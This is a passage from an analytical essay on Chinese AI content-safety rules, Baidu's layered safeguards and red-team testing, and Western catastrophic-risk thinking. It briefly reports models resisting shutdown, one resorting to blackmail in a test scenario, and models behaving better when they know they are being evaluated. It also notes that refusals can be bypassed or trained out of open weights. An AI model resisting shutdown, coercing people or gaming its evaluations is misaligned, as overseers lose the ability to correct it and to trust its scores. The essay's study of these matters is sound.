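| Questions to refuse | At least 95% refused | 300 | 15 | 25 |
| Questions to answer | At most 5% refused | 300 | 15 | 25 |

A model could therefore give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 content questions, the minimum number for that test under the standard, and still pass. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing. A provider's output filter may catch many of the failures before a user sees them.

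The more serious weakness is that the 90% is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each political or discriminatory risk. A model that failed every question on one of them, such as ethnic hatred, would lose 2.5 percentage points and could pass comfortably if it did well on the rest. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for each risk or specify how hard the questions should be.

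Small samples also make the refusal tests somewhat unreliable. Suppose a model refuses 93% of all the questions it should refuse, which is below the pass mark. It would still pass about 10% of the time with a random sample of 300 questions, and about 4% of the time with 500.

The standard limits how often a model may refuse. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political. But the answers still have to avoid harming the national image, so the developer has to teach the model acceptable ones. I expect this to make political control harder to spot, since a smooth and partial answer attracts less attention than a refusal.

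Providers must also repeat their own safety assessment after every important model update, which for Baidu would include ERNIE 5.1 and 5.5 in 2026. Providers must let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, for example through a setting within four clicks of the main screen. This limits the kind of feedback Li was looking forward to in 2023.

### One request through Baidu's safeguards

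Baidu's fullest account of how to meet such rules is *大模型安全解决方案白皮书*, a white paper on large-model security dated 24 August 2023, a week before the public release. Each page of a copy on a personal website has Baidu's copyright notice and the address of its security division, Baidu Security.

The white paper advertises a product for other companies. Baidu writes that the product draws on its security experience with ERNIE, but the copyright page describes the text as reference material with no guarantees. The white paper is good evidence of what Baidu knew how to build in 2023, but weaker evidence of what ERNIE Bot ran then or runs now. Much of it covers security in the narrow sense, such as encrypting customers' data and preventing model theft. The part on content sets out five lines of defence.

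Suppose a user asks a chatbot protected in this way to judge a decision by a Chinese leader.

Baidu's first safeguard is to filter the pre-training data with a model based on ERNIE, which it trained on labelled examples from its content-moderation business. Baidu also uses a list of sensitive words, because it can update the list quickly. The filters remove personal information as well. The filtered data therefore contains less forbidden material than the open web, though filtering at this scale inevitably misses some.

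When the question arrives, an intervention system checks it against rules and keywords. For common "red-line" questions, a function called 红线必答 ("red lines must be answered") supplies a reply that Baidu describes as highly compliant and upholding socialist core values. Other sensitive wording can trigger a standard reply template. In either case, the language model may have written little or none of the answer the user gets.

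If the question gets through, a classifier labels it by topic (political, pornographic, illegal and so on) and by intent (malicious, aggressive, neutral or normal). The question about the leader would presumably count as political and neutral. Both labels are useful because a student and a propagandist may ask about the same subject. The system can then place the question in a rewritten prompt that steers the model towards a compliant answer.

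Next, Baidu fine-tunes the model on instructions and answers that have passed a safety review, then uses RLHF with ready-made reward models to strengthen its preference for safe replies. Wang presented these techniques as alignment with human values, while Baidu Security presents them as part of complying with the content rules.

Finally, a filter checks the draft answer against a dictionary of high-risk words, removes any matches and rewrites the text so it still reads naturally. A word list is fast but crude. Baidu says that automatic checks miss metaphor and irony, among other things, and that difficult cases still need human judgement. It also warns that strict intervention can greatly reduce a model's creativity.

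Wang adds little about compliance in his recorded speeches, and the claims in the white paper are Baidu Security's, not his.

### How Baidu proposed to test a model

Baidu also sells a testing service it calls a "blue army" (蓝军), the Chinese term for a red team, in which testers play the attacker. Software collects risky topics from news and social media, extracts keywords and uses a language model to generate large numbers of test questions. The testers put these to the customer's model, and three kinds of automatic check assess the answers: a list of stock phrases, smaller language models trained on labelled examples, and several large language models. A weighted vote combines the results.

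Under the list of stock phrases, opening with an apology or "as an AI language model" counts as a sign that an answer is safe. This saves time but favors models that refuse. The white paper describes no test for whether a model wrongly declines harmless questions. The 2025 standard fills that gap with its 5% limit on such refusals.

Baidu also acknowledges that its large-model judges often flagged answers whose position was "correct" (立场正确) merely because they touched on an unsafe subject. This suggests that the judges were supposed to assess an answer's political stance as well as its topic. Baidu gives no results for the service, and the white paper still has the placeholder "xx" for its target numbers of test questions and detected risks.

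### Protection or censorship

Chinese officials present the rules as protection. In published answers to reporters, they wrote that generative AI had led to false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias. They said the measures were meant to safeguard national security and the public interest, and to protect the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. On this view, a chatbot that refuses to spread a rumour or incite separatism is working properly, much like one that refuses to help a fraudster. Baidu uses similar terms when it promises customers that its answers about leaders and policies will be objective, accurate, comprehensive and politically neutral.

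Critics see these content rules as censorship. In its report on ERNIE Bot's release, the German broadcaster DW pointed to China's tight control of information about the deadly Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. In the critics' view, a factual question about the crackdown endangers nobody, and a chatbot that avoids it keeps the truth from its users to protect the government. They think calling this "safety" hides the fact that it benefits the government.

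Both descriptions fit parts of the standard. The rules on discrimination, privacy and reputation protect identifiable people, and many Western companies have similar ones. The ban on harming the national image protects the state. I think the critics are right about that category, but that their argument doesn't apply to all 31. The standard combines all the categories in one pass rate, so a score of 95% would not show whether a model was good at refusing fraud, at avoiding criticism of the government, or at both.

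A useful outside test of ERNIE would therefore score political and harmful questions separately, and check whether the answers are true as well as count refusals. Its report would also need to give the version tested and the method. Baidu's app may add fixed replies and filters, while the open weights of ERNIE 4.5 contain only what the model learned in training. Comparing the two would help show where a refusal comes from. The spoken AdvBench test in Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 report covers only harmful questions.

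## How Wang's framing compares with Western discussion of catastrophic risk

China's content rules mostly concern single answers that break the law or hurt someone. Much Western writing on AI safety concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from people misusing AI or losing control of it. No public remark by Wang on loss of control (失控), superintelligence or extreme misuse has surfaced in Chinese or English. That doesn't mean Wang dismisses these risks, since few engineers give speeches about them and most accounts of Wang's speeches are short summaries. A comparison has to rely on Wang's remarks on related subjects.

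### Which harms count

Wang has discussed answers that are wrong or out of date, and aligning output with human norms and values. The "AI for good" principle of October 2024 could cover almost any harm, but Wang did not name a specific harm.

By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, says the framework lists persuasion among the risks and allows the release only of models rated medium or lower. Both details match OpenAI's 2023 version.

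Many Westerners think this focus is mistaken. A 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that developers' own marketing hype could distort their view of where AI is heading, and argued that AI can cause serious policy problems, such as disinformation, without being superintelligent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than build policy around superintelligence. Wang's attention to reliability in ordinary use would fit their view. However, he also believes that general AI is approaching, which they would probably dispute.

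Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, offers a more political reading. It says American talk of "existential risks" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and casts the companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. It says Europe stresses ethics, while China presents AI safety as a global public good. This may explain who benefits from each vocabulary, but the fact that a company benefits from a warning does not make the warning false.

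Western governments have also shifted their emphasis from the risk of losing control of AI to competition and growth, according to 姚旭 and colleagues (2026) in the Fudan University report *全球人工智能治理趋势*. They cite the 2025 Paris summit, which played down safety, and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. The laboratories' frameworks are therefore a poor guide to what Western governments currently want.

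### Who or what causes the harm

Wang has not said who or what might cause a catastrophe, whereas Western researchers usually distinguish between people misusing a model and a model acting against its developers' wishes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries mainly about the second. In Yicai's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, he hopes that a less competitive mood would let developers focus on keeping control of their systems.

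Some experiments suggest that models can resist control. CAICT cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 refused to be shut down in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it. Without such an instruction, the figure was 79%, according to 姚旭 and colleagues. Both reports also mention that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario in which it faced shutdown. The testers built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they do show that a commercially available model was capable of such behaviour.

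In Wang's 2023 account of alignment, the model learns human values from examples and scores. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models behaved more safely when they were being tested. A model like that would earn good scores in training without having the values the scores are meant to measure. Wang's account does not address this possibility, but it was a short explanation for television viewers.

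### What shows that a model is safe

The figures Wang has given for ERNIE, including those for X1.1, measure competence. Western laboratories report such figures too, but they also test their models for dangerous capabilities to assess catastrophic risk.

A refusal test checks whether a model declines to help someone build a weapon, while a capability test measures how much useful help it could give if it did not decline. Capability testers therefore try to get past the model's refusals first. A model could pass the refusal test and still be dangerous if a user found a way around its training. This matters especially for open-weight models such as ERNIE 4.5, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

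METR, an American evaluator, designs tests for whether a model is capable enough to cause severe harm. CAICT notes that METR has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on tests before release, and recommends several related methods to Chinese companies. One disguises a test as a routine task to find out whether a model is hiding what it can do in chemistry or biology. Another obscures whether the model is in training, under test or in real use.

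It is unclear whether outside evaluators have run tests like these on ERNIE. The spoken AdvBench result in Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 report is a refusal score, so it does not answer that question. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提"组织进化三原则"* (2026) reports that ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview performed competitively on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Hackers also need that skill, so there is good reason to test the model for cyberattack ability. The article mentions no safety tests, but a launch report would probably omit them even if Baidu had run them.

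### Who decides on release

Wang has not said publicly who should make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's dangers and safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who decide therefore know the model best, but they also lose money if they delay its release.

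Governments have added some pressure. By September 2025, according to CAICT, 20 developers had signed commitments drawn up by Britain to complete certain tests before release. That year, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models. Even so, American companies, unlike Chinese ones, generally do not need clearance to launch a chatbot.

Chinese regulatory clearance is a stronger outside check, but the national standard it relies on doesn't cover loss of control. A Chinese regulator could hold back a model because of its political answers but have no standard test for whether the model would help design a pathogen.

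### Robin Li's view

Robin Li has said much more about risk than Wang, and not always with the same emphasis. He has known the argument about superintelligence since at least 2015, when he interviewed Elon Musk and Bill Gates. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) records that both stressed research into making smarter-than-human AI safe. Musk wanted "vastly more effort" to go into safety than into advancing AI.

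On 18 May 2023, Li told a congress in Tianjin that humanity's greatest danger lies in stagnation and a lack of invention, not in the uncertainty that innovation brings, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO*. Less than six weeks later, at a World Internet Conference event in Qufu, Li called for comprehensive legal frameworks and ethical standards and for developers to prioritise risk prevention, according to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023).

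The two speeches conflict less than they appear to. The Qufu proposal was for mechanisms that allow experiments and then correct mistakes, so Li's kind of prevention leaves room for innovation. Both speeches came between the strict April draft of China's generative AI rules and the softer final version in July, while Baidu had an obvious interest in the outcome.

Li gave the clearest version in an interview with TIME, held during Baidu's November 2025 conference and published in January 2026 as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Asked whether the United States was being reckless, Li favoured guardrails but wanted regulators to stay half a step behind the technology, watching how it develops before writing rules, because they can't be expected to understand foundation models better than the developers do. He also pointed out that China often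 requires permission where many American states require none, so the lack of a loud Chinese debate about regulation did not mean a lack of regulation.

Staying half a step behind works well when harms are small at first and can be undone, but badly if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. 姚旭 and colleagues write that rules lag behind technology, and that by the time the damage is visible, society may depend on the technology too heavily to control it. They also warn that acting too early could suppress useful work, which is Li's concern. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the first big accident is to be recoverable.

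Li may think it very likely, given his doubts about general AI. He told Campbell that he was not convinced one model could be better than everyone at everything, and added, "I don't think about AGI a lot." He argued that even an Einstein struggles to solve a problem without knowing that it exists. This is a reasonable point about factories, whose problems are often local and undocumented, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, since a model could help someone make a pathogen without being good at everything.

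Li's recent remarks have been about practical matters. In a March 2025 essay, reprinted by the technology site ijiwei, he named ethics and job changes as challenges and wrote that AI should assist human development. At a business summit in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, he called finding profitable uses the most urgent problem, because otherwise the feared AI bubble could become real (第一财经 reported the speech). There he also discussed safety in the sense of road deaths. 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) quotes the claim that driverless taxis have a safety record about ten times as good as human drivers'. Baidu's fleet had covered more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October, so it has an accident record to measure, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

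### Extreme risk in Chinese policy and research

Wang's silence and Li's scepticism are not typical of China as a whole. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in September 2024, listed AI escaping human control as a possible future danger. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. The framework is guidance and, unlike the Interim Measures, does not bind companies.

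Scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao (姚期智), China's only Turing Award winner, signed a statement in Venice in September 2024 calling for a joint international response to catastrophic AI risks. He and Geoffrey Hinton signed another in Shanghai in July 2025, calling for red lines on AI behaviour. That month Yao argued that general AI was arriving faster than expected, and that safety was critical because general AI, unlike traditional algorithms, has no theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence.

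The concern extends to people close to the state. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁春露 (2025) of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, proposes preparing for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster through measures such as safety thresholds, worst-case analysis and backup systems. 姚旭 and colleagues want strict international red lines for a few dangers, including highly autonomous systems that slip out of control and AI attacks on power grids or banks. They recommend flexible rules for less sensitive matters.

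Chinese companies have also made safety promises. CAICT drafted a set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) through an industry alliance in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of its 2026 report. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under six headings, including frontier safety research, risk management, data security and transparency. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what a company wants to be seen doing than of how safe its models are.

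Baidu probably signed the commitments, since it is one of China's largest model developers and CAICT thanks it for supporting the report, but neither fact proves that it did. Signing would also not amount to having a framework for severe risks, with thresholds at which Baidu would delay a model, and it is unclear whether Baidu has one.

### Why Wang's emphasis differs

Legal duties probably reinforced a difference that already existed. Baidu is responsible for what its chatbot writes, and no comparable Chinese rule requires it to publish a plan for catastrophe. But Wang left safety out of the WIPO interview, which dates from around 2019, years before the Interim Measures, and OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, before the American state laws.

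Wang's commercial role may matter more. In an interview with Fortune China (2016), Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as unrealistic. The following year Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), then Baidu's president, sat on a panel, and 博鳌亚洲论坛 (2017) wrote in its summary that AI replacing humans existed only in science-fiction films. Zhang left Baidu in 2019 and moved to Tsinghua University, according to World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. In 2024 he signed the Venice statement on catastrophic risk.

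Zhang seems to have been able to speak freely once he had left, but AI also improved enormously between 2017 and 2024, which could have changed his mind in any job. The panel summary also does not attribute the science-fiction line to him. Dario Amodei's career further complicates the commercial explanation. *Anthropic创始人，到底在"百度"经历了什么？* (成, 2026) recounts that Amodei joined Baidu in 2014 and worked on speech recognition under Ng, in competition with a team led by Wang and Jia Lei. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which both sells AI and warns about it. Selling models therefore doesn't prevent an executive from discussing catastrophe, although Anthropic's customers and investors may reward such talk more than Baidu's do.

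The occasions on which Wang spoke explain much of his framing, since most were product launches or industry conferences. The exception was the governance session in October 2024. It took place a month after the Venice statement, but Baidu Tech Salon's condensed summary contains nothing about extreme risk.

Expectations about AI progress explain Li's position better than Wang's. Li doubts that an all-purpose general AI will exist, so it makes sense that he worries about profits and jobs. Wang has repeatedly spoken of the dawn of general AI. Yao has a similar expectation and concludes that safety governance is urgent, but Wang has not publicly drawn that conclusion. However, Wang gives no date for general AI, and someone who expects it in several decades could reasonably leave safety governance for later.

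*Anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", which causes some confusion in translation but probably doesn't explain the gap between Wang's framing and Western discussion. CAICT translates the single word as "security and safety" in the web address for the industry commitments. But 失控 ("loss of control") is much less ambiguous, and no remark by Wang that uses it about AI has surfaced.
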